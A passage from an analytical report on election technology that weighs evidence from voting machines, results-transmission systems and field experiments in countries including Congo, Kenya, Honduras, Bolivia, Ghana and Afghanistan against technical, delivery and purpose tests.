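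The result itself was more believable than in 2018. The commission gave Tshisekedi 73 per cent, and this time it published presidential results by station, as a 2022 law required. MOE CENCO-ECC (2023), the joint church mission, ran its own count at a random sample of 1,056 stations, enough to be accurate to about three percentage points. It found that one candidate had won more than half the votes, according to Foxtime's *Présidentielle 2023*. That agrees with the official result, but a parallel count only checks whether votes were added up correctly. It would not detect votes cast illegally, and private individuals had been found with voting machines.

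The commission still left a lot unchecked. It announced results from 64,196 of 75,478 planned stations and never published the rest. It put the station results online only after the deadline for challenging them. The law required it to take its totals from the hand counts at the local centres, but it took them from the machines, and it held no audit afterwards. In 2018 officials could in principle have used the paper to correct the machines, but by 2023 they had largely stopped looking at it. The result again took eleven days, so Congo fails on speed a second time. *Vote électronique en RDC* (Gerold, Mérino and Kapay, 2025) similarly argues that in both elections the machines were meant to save money and simplify logistics, and did not necessarily make the results more credible.

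### A failed machine in the Dominican Republic and an ignored one in Venezuela

The Dominican Republic held municipal elections on 16 February 2020. Voters in 18 large municipalities, which together had more than 60 per cent of the country's voters, were to use touchscreens that printed a ballot. When voting began, many screens did not show all the parties. Technicians had learned of the problem the evening before and spent the night trying to reload the ballots. The head of the electoral board later said that about half the machines were affected. About four hours after the polls opened, the board suspended the election nationwide, including in places that were using paper.

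Many young Dominicans suspected sabotage and protested for weeks. Auditors from the Organization of American States found no sign of an attack. They blamed inadequate testing and a fault in the software that loaded the ballots. The board reran the election on paper on 15 March and used paper again for the presidential vote in July, which the opposition won. The machines fail all three tests, but the failure was visible within hours, and voters got a valid election a month later.

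Venezuela's voting machines had worked for twenty years before the 2024 presidential election. They store each vote, print a slip that the voter puts in a box, and at the end of the day print a tally sheet with a code that makes the sheet hard to forge. Party witnesses are entitled to copies. On election night, 28 July, the electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won with 51 per cent, to 44 per cent for Edmundo González. It never published the results from each machine, and said that hackers had disrupted transmission.

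The opposition had prepared for this. Its witnesses collected the printed sheets, often despite officials' refusal to hand them over, and volunteers scanned them and put them online. The sheets came from over 80 per cent of the roughly 30,000 machines, and showed about 67 per cent of the vote for González and 30 per cent for Maduro. UN experts examined a sample and found the security features of genuine sheets. The council cancelled its usual post-election audits, the Supreme Court confirmed Maduro's victory, and he was sworn in for a new term in January 2025.

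Venezuela passes the technical and delivery tests but fails the purpose test, because the announced result did not match the count. Better machines would have prevented the Dominican failure, and a full test a week earlier would probably have shown that parties were missing from the screens. Better machines would not have helped in Venezuela, where the output was already accurate enough to show who had won but no court or council was willing to act on it. The same is true of Congo in 2018, except that outsiders there had to rely on a leak and on church observers, while any Venezuelan with a phone could look up a local tally sheet.

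### Faster counts and fewer spoiled ballots

Supporters of the machines reply, with some justification, that these scandals are not typical, and that in most elections machines count faster and spoil fewer votes. A touchscreen does not let a voter mark two candidates by mistake, and researchers have measured gains of this kind in Brazil and India. The Philippine results show that scanners can save weeks. Congo's machines also made a ballot with hundreds of candidates manageable, although so many voters needed help with the screens that ballot secrecy suffered. When the bishops' observers interviewed 84,930 people who had received help, 18 per cent could not say that they had chosen freely.

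But the time saved depends on what held up the result before. Philippine results had been slow because officials counted and added up the votes by hand, and scanners fixed that. In Congo, bad roads and work at the local centres took much of the time, and a quicker count at the polling station did not help. Iraq's count was quick from the start, but the result was not final until the complaints were resolved.

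| Election | Machine | Technical test | Delivery test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congo 2018 | Ballot printer | Borderline pass | Fail | Fail |
| Congo 2023 | Ballot printer | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Iraq 2018 | Scanner | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Iraq 2021 | Scanner | Unclear | Pass | Fail |
| Iraq 2025 | Scanner | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Philippines, six elections 2010–2025 | Scanner | Pass | Pass | Pass |
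| Namibia 2014 | Memory only | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Namibia 2019 | Memory only | Unclear | Pass | Pass |
| Dominican Republic 2020 (municipal) | Ballot printer | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Venezuela 2024 | Memory and paper slip | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The Dominican and Venezuelan elections in the last two rows do not belong in a failure rate, because they were included for what went wrong in them. In the other four countries, three of 13 national elections failed the delivery test and four failed the purpose test. All of these failures were among the five elections in Congo and Iraq, the two fragile states. None of the eight elections in the Philippines and Namibia failed either test, but six of the eight were in the Philippines, so they are much weaker evidence about fragility than elections in eight separate countries would be. The purpose verdicts also rely on speed, because dates are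 easy to find for every election. If the test had been whether the public believed the result, Namibia's 2019 election would probably have failed.

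## Court rulings and observer reports on results transmission

In Congo in 2018 and Venezuela in 2024, most polling stations probably counted the votes correctly, and the election authorities then announced different results. Results transmission is meant to prevent this by making each station's figures public before anyone at a higher level can change them.

### From the tally sheet to the published total

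When the count ends, polling officers write the totals by hand on the tally sheet, and the party agents sign it and take copies. An officer photographs or scans the sheet and sends it to a central server over a mobile or satellite connection. Clerks or software turn the handwriting into figures, and a program adds them up and publishes them. The paper original follows by road. Each step can fail in its own way:

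| Step | What can go wrong | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the sheet | Bad arithmetic or false figures | A recount of the ballots |
| Sending it | No signal, a flat battery, an operator who can't log in | A list of stations that have not reported |
| Receiving it | A full disk or an overloaded server | Server logs |
| Reading the figures | Typing errors or misread handwriting | Comparing the figures with the image |
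| Publishing them | The website crashes, or officials stop updating it | Anyone can see it |
| The legal count | Someone alters the paper or the district totals | Comparing the totals with the images and the agents' copies |

Many countries treat the transmitted figures as provisional and base the legal result on a slower count of the original result sheets. Early provisional figures are unrepresentative because towns with good phone coverage report first. A candidate who is popular in the countryside will trail at first and catch up later, even if nobody cheats.

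Some of the systems below sent only typed numbers, and others sent images of the signed tally sheets, which outsiders can check more easily. Researchers have tested, notably in Afghanistan, whether photographing tally sheets deters fraud.

Few of the elections below have a count of polling stations where the announced figure differed from the signed sheet, so the purpose test here uses another measure. A system passes if parties and observers could see images of at least 90 per cent of the signed sheets before the authorities declared a winner. This shows whether outsiders could check the addition, but not whether the sheets were filled in honestly.

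### Kenya's collapse, annulment and public forms

In Kenya's March 2013 election, polling officers used mobile phones to send in provisional totals. The system collapsed after roughly half the polling stations or fewer had reported, and a programming error had multiplied the number of rejected ballots by eight. The electoral commission abandoned the electronic count and waited for officials to bring paper forms to Nairobi. Five days after the vote, it declared that Uhuru Kenyatta had won without a runoff, with 50.07 per cent, about 8,000 votes more than he needed. The Supreme Court upheld the result because the paper forms were the legal record and the electronic figures were only provisional.

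Kenya then required electronic transmission by law. In the August 2017 election, officers had to send each station's figures and a scan of its signed sheet, Form 34A, to the constituency and national tallying centres at the same time. Constituency officials added up the figures on Form 34B. More than 11,000 of about 41,000 stations had no 3G or 4G coverage, so officers there were supposed to travel until they found a signal. The typed totals came in quickly. On 11 August, three days after the vote, the commission declared that Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by about 1.4 million votes.

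Odinga petitioned the Supreme Court, claiming among other things that many results had arrived without the scan. The Supreme Court of Kenya's full judgment, *Presidential Petition No. 1 of 2017* (2017), records that when the judges asked about the missing forms, the commission's lawyer replied that the commission had declared the result from the constituency forms, because the Court of Appeal had recently ruled that these were the source document. The judges wondered aloud whether he was admitting that some station forms had not arrived.

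The commission also opposed a request to open its servers, arguing that access would endanger the data. The Supreme Court of Kenya ordered read-only access, with permission to copy, but the commission still withheld the logs. These "would have proved or disproved" the claim of hacking, according to a passage quoted in hbriefs' *Raila Amolo Odinga ors v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission ors*. Because the commission held the records, the judges put the burden of proof on it and found that it had not shown that it transmitted the results lawfully.

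On 1 September 2017 the Supreme Court of Kenya annulled the election, with two judges dissenting, and ordered a new one within 60 days. Its short ruling that day, *Raila Amolo Odinga v Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission* (2017), cited "irregularities and illegalities" in the transmission of results, among other failings. The Carter Center (2017) stressed that the court annulled the election despite the wide margin of victory.

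The judgment is good evidence that the commission did not use the system as planned, but much weaker evidence that the totals were wrong. A Kenyan observer group's own count at a random sample of stations put Kenyatta at 54 per cent, plus or minus two points, which agrees with the official figure. The commission also produced the forms, depositing 41,451 Forms 34A with the court about 48 hours after Odinga filed his petition, according to The Standard's *Why Njoki's report on IEBC forms supports the majority judges decision*. But that was more than a week after the declaration, and nobody outside the commission could establish how many forms it had held when it named the winner. Kenya 2017 therefore fails the delivery test and is unclear on the other two. Odinga boycotted the repeat election in October, which Kenyatta won with 98 per cent.

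In August 2022 the commission put images of Form 34A on a public website as they arrived and left the public to add them up. More than 90 per cent of the 46,229 forms were online within about a day, and newspapers and parties ran their own tallies. Lawyers interviewed for The Standard's *How 2017 Supreme Court annulment of presidential election is shaping IEBC's vote* traced this approach, and the commission's slow, careful official tally, to the 2017 ruling.

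The 2022 result was far closer than the one in 2017. William Ruto won with 50.5 per cent to Odinga's 48.8, and four of the seven commissioners disowned the announcement. According to the law-reporting service Kenya Law (2022), the Supreme Court had to decide, among other questions, whether anyone had interfered with the uploads and whether the forms online differed from the originals. This time court officials could inspect the servers and compare the forms. They found no significant differences. The judges upheld the result unanimously, and Kenya's 2022 election passes all three tests.

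Phone coverage improved in those five years, and the staff had used similar tablets before, so the court doesn't deserve all the credit. But neither factor explains why the commission published the forms.

### Stalled uploads in Nigeria and Pakistan

Nigeria's electoral commission, INEC, promised that in the presidential election on 25 February 2023, officers would photograph each polling unit's result sheet with the tablet used to verify voters and upload it to a public portal. The portal had worked in several state elections. On election night, officers could upload the parliamentary sheets but not the presidential ones. INEC later explained that the software tried to match each contest to a state, so the server returned an error for the presidential election, which belongs to no single state. The first presidential sheets did not appear until hours after polls closed. INEC started announcing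 state totals the next day and declared Bola Tinubu the winner on 1 March, while officers were still uploading sheets. Many of the images were too blurred to read.

Nigeria's Supreme Court upheld the result in October 2023. It held that a failure to upload result sheets was no reason to annul an election, because Nigeria's law, unlike Kenya's, let the electoral commission, INEC, decide how to send in results. The 2023 election fails the technical and delivery tests. Whether it passes the purpose test is unclear, because it is uncertain how many legible sheets were online when INEC declared the winner.

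Although the images were late, BBC journalists could use them to check the result in Rivers, whose 2015 figures had also looked suspicious. They added up about 6,000 images from the state. Tinubu's official total was about 106,000 votes higher than the journalists' count, and his rival Peter Obi's was about 50,000 lower. The Nigerian observer group Yiaga Africa had estimated from a random sample that Tinubu won about 22 per cent of the vote in Rivers, but INEC announced 44 per cent. Nationally, Yiaga's estimate agreed with the official result. So someone probably changed the figures in Rivers while the state total was being compiled, but not by enough to decide the presidency.

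Pakistan's 2018 results transmission system was a phone app for officers at about 85,000 polling stations to photograph the tally sheet, Form 45. Late on election night, the election commission told officers to stop using the app, saying it had crashed. The state agency that built it said it had not. The law called for provisional results by 2 a.m., but the first official result came at about 4 a.m. Losing parties complained that officers had sent party agents out during the count or refused them copies of the form.

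For the February 2024 election, Pakistan's election commission bought a different system and said it could work without the internet. The government then suspended mobile phone service across the country on polling day, citing security. Many officers had to deliver results in person, and some constituencies took until the third day to report theirs. Candidates allied with Imran Khan, the jailed former prime minister, published their agents' copies of Form 45, which records the count at each polling station, and said the forms contradicted the constituency totals. The commission posted its own copies in early March, after the 14-day legal deadline and after parliament had chosen a prime minister.

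A party agent's copy of a results form is easier to forge than an official scan, so the opposition's forms don't prove its claim. The commission could have tested that claim immediately by publishing its own scans. Both Pakistani elections count as failures on delivery and purpose. The technical result is unclear for both because there is no reliable figure for how many polling stations transmitted their results.

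### Late rural votes in Honduras and Bolivia

Early on 27 November 2017, Honduras's electoral tribunal announced presidential results from 57 per cent of stations, with the opposition's Salvador Nasralla five points ahead of President Juan Orlando Hernández. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras Final Report General Elections 2017* explains that these results came only from stations that had managed to transmit them. About 29 per cent of stations had not, mostly for lack of phone coverage, and more than 90 per cent of those were rural. As their tally sheets reached the capital by road, Nasralla's lead shrank and then reversed. Hernández won by about a point and a half, which was enough because Honduras elects its president in one round by simple majority.

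If all stations had been the same size, Hernández would have needed a lead of about ten points in the remaining 43 per cent. Such a lead is plausible for a party with a rural base, and the EU mission found that rural areas also had more registered voters and higher turnout. But the tribunal had let the public believe that the first 57 per cent of stations were a fair sample. It had also stopped publishing images for several hours that first night without saying why.

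On 29 November, a data-entry server failed. EU technicians who were present said its disk was full and saw no sign of altered data. The Organization of American States (OAS), which sent its own computer experts, was much more critical. According to its *General Elections Honduras November 26, 2017 Final Report*, the fault continued after staff added storage, and they replaced the main server without preserving the evidence. The contractor's employees could log in remotely with full privileges and without supervision. Someone had entered 464 tally sheets by an improper route, and no one could say who. The OAS found no specific act of fraud but concluded that the system could not have prevented fraud. On 17 December, the day the tribunal declared Hernández the winner, the OAS secretary general called for a new election (OAS (2017)). At least 22 people died in the protests.

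The EU and OAS missions disagreed more about the computers than about the tally sheets. The tribunal recounted the ballots from almost 5,000 polling stations that had not transmitted results, and the totals barely changed, though the opposition did not attend. The opposition later gave the EU mission its copies of 14,363 of the 18,128 tally sheets. The mission compared a large random sample of these with the published originals and found virtually no difference. The OAS also found that almost all the sheets matched, but warned that party agents' copies have no safeguards against forgery.

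Altering the 464 sheets could hardly have decided the election without leaving traces. Hernández won by about 50,000 votes, so someone would have had to shift the margin by more than 100 votes per sheet, at stations where fewer than 200 people had voted on average. The opposition's copies should have exposed changes that large. Comparing sheets would not reveal ballot stuffing, though, and OAS observers at the recounts saw ballots that looked new and had never been folded.

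Results transmission in Honduras's 2017 election fails the technical test because about 71 per cent of stations transmitted. It also fails the delivery test because there were interruptions and some stations had to use trucks instead. It passes the purpose test because the images from all stations were online before the tribunal declared the winner.

The OAS mission had also identified a late shift in the count that it called statistically improbable. In the Honduran department of La Paz, the governing party's average share rose from 44 to 56 per cent in the last third of polling stations counted. The OAS made a similar argument in Bolivia two years later, with bigger consequences.

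A presidential candidate in Bolivia can win in the first round with 40 per cent of the vote and a ten-point lead. On the evening of 20 October 2019, the provisional count stopped at 83.85 per cent of tally sheets, with President Evo Morales 7.9 points ahead of Carlos Mesa. Officials gave several explanations for the halt and resumed updates almost a day later, at about 95 per cent, with the lead at just over ten points. That evening the OAS mission expressed alarm at what it called a "drastic and hard-to-explain" change of trend. The final lead was 10.57 points. On 10 November the OAS reported that its audit had found serious problems, and Morales resigned the same day under pressure from protesters, the police and the army. More than 30 people died in the crisis.

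For his lead to grow from 7.9 to 10.57 points, Morales needed to win the last 16 per cent of sheets by about 25 points. Many of those sheets came from rural areas that had always favoured him, and his lead had been growing steadily before the halt, so the margin is less suspicious than it would be in a random sample.

Analysts can also predict the late sheets from earlier ones at the same voting centre, because most centres contain several stations whose voters come from the same neighbourhood. If three of a centre's four stations reported before the halt and gave Morales 70 per cent, the fourth should be close to 70 too. John Curiel and Jack Williams made this kind of prediction and estimated a final lead of about 10.5 points, nearly the same as the official one. The OAS's consultant had separately reported a sudden jump for Morales in the last 5 per cent of sheets. Nicolás Idrobo, Dorothy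 Kronick and Francisco Rodríguez traced this jump to the exclusion of some sheets and to a method that performs badly at the edge of the data, and found that it disappeared when they corrected both.

The statistical claim therefore fails, but the audit had other evidence. The auditors found that data had passed through servers the electoral authorities had not disclosed. They also examined 4,692 suspicious sheets and found 226 on which one person seemed to have filled in or signed for several officials. Those sheets recorded about 38,000 votes for Morales, 91 per cent of their total, and he had cleared the ten-point threshold by only about 35,000. Discarding all 226 would have left his lead at almost exactly ten points, because it would also have reduced the total vote. Some may have been honest sheets that one literate official completed for the others. The evidence supports doubt about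 whether Morales avoided a runoff, but it does not show that he stole the election during the halt.

Bolivia's 2019 results transmission system passes the technical test because results from about 95 per cent of polling stations got through. It fails the delivery test because officials suspended it, but passes the purpose test because images of the tally sheets were online.

Bolivia built a new provisional results system for the October 2020 election but dropped it the day before the vote because tests had not shown that it would give reliable figures. The country had to wait five days for the official count. Private sample counts at around midnight showed Luis Arce far ahead, and he won by 26 points. His opponents conceded. The 2020 system fails the delivery test. It also fails the purpose test because it published nothing, although the official count put its sheets online. Whether it passes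 the technical test is unclear. In 2025 the commission published provisional results from more than 90 per cent of stations on the night of both the August vote and the October runoff, and the official counts confirmed them. The 2025 system passes all three tests.

### Software that misread Honduran tally sheets

In 2017 Honduras used double-blind entry to digitize handwritten results sheets. Two clerks type in the same sheet without seeing each other's work, and someone checks it again if their entries differ. If each clerk independently mistypes one figure in 200, both will mistype the same figure once in 40,000, and even then their entries will usually differ. By 2021 a new electoral council had replaced this method with intelligent character recognition, software that reads handwritten digits. Staff at the voting centre could accept or correct its reading.

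The 2021 election went well politically despite technical problems. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras 2021 Final Report* (2022) states that less than 48 hours before the vote, the council had distributed only 1,471 of 6,383 transmission kits. Fewer than half of the voting centres transmitted results on election night. Still, the council announced its first results on time, from 16 per cent of stations. They showed Xiomara Castro clearly ahead, and she won by 14 points. Her main opponent conceded two days after the vote.

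Almost 10 per cent of the presidential sheets failed arithmetic checks, as did a quarter of the congressional sheets in the department around the capital. Some congressional sheets also had improbably high totals for single candidates, which the mission thought were probably due to tampering. Honduras 2021 fails the technical and delivery tests. Its result on the purpose test is unclear because the council published the sheets it had tabulated but did not account for the rest.

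The next election, on 30 November 2025, was closer, so the problems were harder to miss. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Honduras 2025 Final Report* traces many of them to the summer. Congress approved the budget only in June. Each of the three main parties had one seat on the council, and in July they disagreed about how the transmission system should work. Supporters of the governing party, LIBRE, kept bidders from reaching the council's offices, and its councillor stopped attending meetings. The council did nothing for four weeks. CEPR, a Washington think tank that also sent observers, reports that the contract was awarded on 29 August, a month late, and that the rules for handling the data were not final until the day before the vote.

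The compromise that ended the deadlock made the work harder. Staff would have to check every machine-read sheet against its image, get the council's approval for each correction, and then recheck the corrected sheets. In practice all three councillors had to agree, so any of them could block a correction.

A national rehearsal on 9 November used 768 kits at about 1,450 stations. Only 36 per cent of the expected tally sheets arrived, and 22 per cent of the fingerprint readers connected. The satellite equipment did not meet the specification, and wrongly configured SIM cards worked on one phone network but not the other. Operators had trouble logging in, and the software often misread figures. With three weeks left, the council could fix some of these problems but could not redesign the system.

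The fingerprint checks went better on polling day than the rehearsal had suggested. Staff used the readers consistently at nine out of ten stations that EU observers visited, which matched the threshold for the technical test. At the others, the readers broke down or staff struggled to operate them. The council told staff to remove the SIM cards if a poor connection was slowing recognition. Rodríguez Balmaceda (2026), in *Protecting Elections in Honduras*, reports that the readers worked especially poorly for elderly voters, which added to crowding and delays.

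LIBRE's councillor and the government then alleged mismatches between the readers' voter counts and 14,000 tally sheets, adding up to 982,142 votes, more than a quarter of the total. CEPR confirmed that the sheets consistently showed more voters than the readers did. It noted that staff could legitimately bypass a faulty reader, but could not establish how much of the gap this explained. The council's rules had allowed mismatched sheets into the preliminary count.

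The council presented its first results, from 34 per cent of stations, four hours after polls closed and an hour past the legal deadline. Fewer than half of the roughly 1,800 satellite units worked properly. The results website crashed repeatedly, and the contractor said the site received about 2.7 million visits each time it came back. By early morning, 57 per cent of the presidential sheets had been tabulated. The next day the contractor discovered 16,708 sheets, 3,880 of them presidential, that had arrived during the night but that the servers had lacked the capacity to process. Including them would have raised the presidential figure to about 77 per cent, a Honduran record. The late discovery looked like fraud to many people.

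Reading the sheets caused the longest delay. The EU Election Observation Mission estimated that the recognition software was right well under half the time, so polling staff had to retype most figures late at night after a full day's work, and they missed some. A presidential sheet with five candidates has eight figures, including blank votes, spoiled votes and the total. Even software that read each figure correctly 90 per cent of the time would get all eight right on only 43 per cent of sheets.

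Checking began on 1 December, stopped two days later because of software errors, and finished on 13 December. LIBRE's councillor then held up the corrections for more than a week, until the other two councillors dropped the unanimity rule. The council corrected the presidential figures on 22 and 23 December, more than three weeks after the vote. Until then, parties had raw data files containing the misread numbers, which they took for evidence of fraud. They filed complaints about votes that the actual sheets had already recorded for them.

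Recounts of inconsistent sheets were running at the same time. The council had expected each station to take 45 minutes, but party-appointed staff dragged some out to 12 hours. EU observers reported staff from different parties agreeing to enter zeros without counting the ballots.

On 24 December the council declared Nasry Asfura president by 27,026 votes over Nasralla, with 98.2 per cent of sheets tabulated. It had no usable result from 347 stations. At about 200 voters each, these stations had some 70,000 votes, and Nasralla would have needed to win them by almost 40 points. That is very unlikely in a race this close, but the council could have settled the question by finishing the recount. The EU mission concluded that the technical problems had not affected the integrity of the tabulated results, which matched both an observer group's sample and another organisation's nearly complete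 count. The nearly complete count is stronger evidence, because few samples are precise enough to confirm a margin of 0.7 points. CEPR ran simulations and also found no evidence of fraud in the presidential race, though it could not assess every irregularity in the data.

Results transmission in Honduras's 2025 election failed the technical and delivery tests but passed the purpose test, because parties and observers could see the results sheets. The observer mission recommended returning to double-blind entry for the next election.

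| Election | Results received | Technical test | Delivery test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya 2013 | About half of stations or fewer | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Kenya 2017 | Totals quickly, but an unknown share of scans | Unclear | Fail | Unclear |
| Kenya 2022 | Over 90% of images within about a day | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nigeria 2023 | No presidential sheets for hours | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
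| Pakistan 2018 | No agreed figure | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Pakistan 2024 | No reliable figure | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Honduras 2017 | About 71% of stations | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Honduras 2021 | Under half of voting centres | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Honduras 2025 | About 77% by morning, 57% tabulated | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Bolivia 2019 | 84% before the halt, about 95% a day later | Pass | Fail | Pass |
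| Bolivia 2020 | System not used | Unclear | Fail | Fail |
| Bolivia 2025 | Over 90% on both nights | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Results transmission failed on delivery in ten of the 12 elections, the worst record of any equipment so far. Nigeria's election was included because transmission failed there, and without it the figure is nine of 11. The series for the other four countries are complete, but those countries are known for disputed results, so the failure rate for all results systems is probably lower. Fragility explains little of the pattern. Bolivia, which is outside the OECD's fragile groups, failed twice and then succeeded, as Kenya did.

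Three of the five systems that met the purpose criterion failed on delivery. In Honduras in 2017 and 2025 and in Bolivia in 2019, the early figures were slow, partial or interrupted, and people died in two of the three crises. Yet outsiders could later test the fraud claims polling station by polling station, because the authorities had published the tally sheets. An electoral commission in a country with bad phone coverage may not be able to promise results on election night, but it can put every tally sheet online before it names a winner.

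## Field experiments and natural experiments

Logs, audits and court rulings can show whether election equipment worked, but they seldom show what effect it had. Kenya's 2022 election went better than its 2017 election, but too much else had changed to credit the equipment alone. Measuring the technology's effect requires a comparison that holds other factors constant.

Random assignment is the most reliable way to create comparable groups. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 400 polling stations and installs a camera wherever the coin lands heads. On average, the two groups will have equally honest officers and equally determined parties, and will also be alike in ways nobody thought to measure. If fraud differs between them by more than chance would produce, the cameras caused the difference.

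Electoral commissions rarely assign machines at random, but their rules sometimes create comparisons that are almost as good. If a commission sends machines only to towns with more than 40,000 voters, a town with 40,100 voters gets them and a very similar town with 39,900 does not. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

Nobody seems to have used a field or natural experiment to compare similar polling stations with and without biometric verification devices. Ghana sent devices to every station in 2012, so researchers there randomised which stations had observers.

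### Device breakdowns in Ghana, 2012

For the election of 7 December 2012, Ghana's electoral commission gave about 26,000 polling stations a device to verify voters' fingerprints, and kept 7,500 spares. Golden, Ofosu and Sonnet (2021), in *Biometric Identification Machine Failure and Electoral Fraud*, report that batteries overheated or ran down, and that devices froze, reportedly for two hours or more, when staff changed the batteries. The commission refused President John Mahama's request to accept voter cards where devices had failed, and a few hundred stations reopened the next day. The Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), a respected group, recorded a breakdown at about 19 per cent of the stations it watched.

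Golden and colleagues worked with CODEO in 60 constituencies in four of Ghana's ten regions. They picked 30 per cent of the polling stations in each constituency at random, then randomly chose which of those would have an observer all day. This gave 1,292 stations with an observer and about 1,000 without.

| Outcome | With an observer | Without an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Device broke down at some point | 17% | 35% |
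| Local voter list differed in length from the official one | 13% | 26% |
| Votes in excess of registered voters, as a share of registered voters | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| More ballots in the box than people who voted | 3% | 6% |

The first three differences are too large to be chance. The last, the measure of ballot stuffing, is not.

Stations were assigned to the two groups by lot, but the researchers learned of breakdowns differently in each. Observers saw breakdowns themselves, while at the other stations staff arrived after closing and asked two party agents what had happened during the day. Golden and colleagues argue that agents should miss more than a trained observer would, and observers did report more late openings and missing materials. When the researchers limited the unobserved group to stations where two people gave the same answer, the gap in breakdowns was still 16 percentage points.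 The two were usually agents of rival parties, who had little reason to invent the same breakdown, so the difference in reporting probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

The observers may also have pushed trouble towards nearby stations, which would make the unobserved group look worse. The researchers could check this because they had also randomly set the share of sampled stations with observers in each constituency at 30, 50 or 80 per cent. Unobserved stations in the 30 per cent constituencies should be the least affected, and devices broke down at 28.5 per cent of them. Compared with that rate, an observer reduced breakdowns by 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 2 to 21. An observer therefore prevented perhaps 40 per cent of breakdowns, rather than half.

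### Sabotage or careless handling

Golden and colleagues think some of the breakdowns were deliberate. Party agents sat inside the polling stations, where they could steal spare batteries or leave a device in the sun. Once a device failed, they could stuff the ballot box while the officer was busy, or press the officer to let people vote without a check.

The experiment does not distinguish sabotage from carelessness, because an observer would discourage both. CODEO forbade its observers to touch the equipment, but an officer who knows that someone is taking notes may be more careful to change the batteries on time. Debrah, Effah and Owusu-Mensah (2019), in *Does the use of a biometric system guarantee an acceptable election's outcome*, interviewed 126 of the temporary staff who had operated the devices and judged that only 13 had a fair understanding of them. Some had taken the batteries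 out of the devices out of curiosity. The interviews took place more than three years after the election, so people's memories may be unreliable. But the commission's remedy was to reprogram the devices to warn staff when the batteries were low, which also suggests a handling problem.

The evidence on party competition is mixed. Devices broke down at 28 per cent of stations in competitive constituencies and 20 per cent in party strongholds. This fits sabotage, since stolen votes are more likely to change the result of a close race. But the comparison is not randomised, and competitive constituencies may differ in other ways, such as having longer queues that drain the batteries. The gap was also almost the same at stations with and without observers. If observers had been stopping party saboteurs, the gap should have been smaller at stations with observers.

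In competitive constituencies, unobserved stations had more breakdowns where more of the other stations had observers. This is better evidence for sabotage, because a party might well target a station that had no observer, but staff would not become more careless because a nearby station had one. The pattern could still have an innocent explanation. CODEO's observers could report missing materials to their supervisors, so local officials may have sent spare devices and technicians to the observed stations first.

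Ballot stuffing was also more common where devices failed. Where the device kept working, about 3 per cent of stations had too many ballots in the box, with or without an observer. Where it broke down, the figure was 5 per cent with an observer and 12 per cent without. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the breakdowns at random. A weak or partisan officer could cause both problems. A breakdown also disrupts record-keeping, so some of the extra ballots may have come from real voters whom nobody recorded.

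Sabotage probably caused some of the breakdowns, but the experiment does not show how many. Devices still failed at 17 per cent of stations with observers, so Ghana's system would have failed the technical test even without sabotage.

### The Supreme Court case over unverified votes

The commission declared Mahama the winner with 50.7 per cent of the vote to Nana Akufo-Addo's 47.7, according to the German broadcaster DW's *Ghana election valid*. Akufo-Addo and two colleagues asked the Supreme Court to cancel 3.9 million votes from 10,199 polling stations. One of their main claims was that officers had let people vote without biometric verification.

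In August 2013, the nine judges rejected the verification claim by five to four, according to Arku's *Supreme Court corrects error in election petition judgment*. They rejected the claims about excess votes and missing signatures by the same margin, but with a slightly different majority. The court first recorded one judge, Paul Baffoe-Bonnie, on both sides of the verification question, then corrected the record to show that he had upheld the claim and wanted a rerun in the affected areas. Akufo-Addo said he disagreed with the decision but accepted it.

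In the Supreme Court of Ghana's *Presidential Election Petition* (2013), the petitioners relied mainly on results forms from polling stations to show that people had voted without being verified. The presiding judge, William Atuguba, found the forms unreliable on this point. A few officers had filled in a space about voters admitted by another procedure, although the electoral commission had never sent out the paperwork for it. He concluded that the petitioners had not proved any unverified voting beyond a small amount that the commission's chairman admitted.

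The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how many people voted without being verified. Lawyers whom Debrah and colleagues interviewed put the number of affected stations at 2,240, but that figure is one side's claim. The experiment gives an independent indication. Golden and colleagues asked, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (many), how many people had voted although their biometric details did not match. The average was 0.14 at unobserved stations and 0.04 at observed ones, so such votes were rare, though more common at unobserved stations.

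### Photographing tally sheets in Afghanistan

Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010 was vulnerable to small frauds. Each province elected several members, and the seats went to the candidates with the most individual votes. A ballot could list hundreds of candidates, so a few extra votes at each station could win a seat. Officials posted a copy of each tally sheet outside the polling centre and sent another to a provincial office, where someone with the right connections could change that copy.

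For *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015), Callen and Long sent staff to photograph the posted results sheets the morning after the vote, then compared them with the official figures published about a month later. At least one candidate's total had changed at 78 per cent of the voting points where they had both sets of figures. They found sheets at only a minority of voting points, so 78 per cent is not a national estimate.

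The experiment covered 471 polling centres in 19 provincial capitals. On election day, staff delivered a letter to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres. The letter warned that researchers would photograph the tally sheets the next day and look for changes. The other 233 managers got no letter.

The clearest effect was on theft. Residents reported that candidates' agents had stolen or damaged materials at 18.9 per cent of the centres without a letter and 8.1 per cent of those with one. Thieves typically wanted to alter or replace the forms, but a count can still be dishonest when no forms are stolen.

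The letters also seem to have reduced votes for well-connected candidates. Callen and Long used an index of political ties to pick the best-connected strong candidate in each province. These candidates averaged about 21 votes at voting points where the manager received no letter and about 15 where the manager received one, a fall of roughly a quarter. Other candidates' votes did not change. The letters went to managers, not voters, so they are unlikely to have changed whom people supported. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 fewer votes to one more, though the result is firmer when the researchers leave out the most extreme totals.

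The number of votes that changed between the photograph and the official figure is the most direct measure, but also the least certain. The letters made managers more likely to post their sheets, so researchers found 20 per cent of the sheets at warned centres and 15 per cent at the others. The extra sheets might come from unusually honest managers or unusually careless ones. Callen and Long calculated the effect under both extremes and estimated that the letters prevented between 9 and 17 altered votes per voting point for candidates with ties to the provincial official in charge of adding up. With sampling error included, the range runs from 32 fewer altered votes to 8 more, so this measure alone doesn't show that the letters worked.

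### Similar trials in Uganda and Colombia

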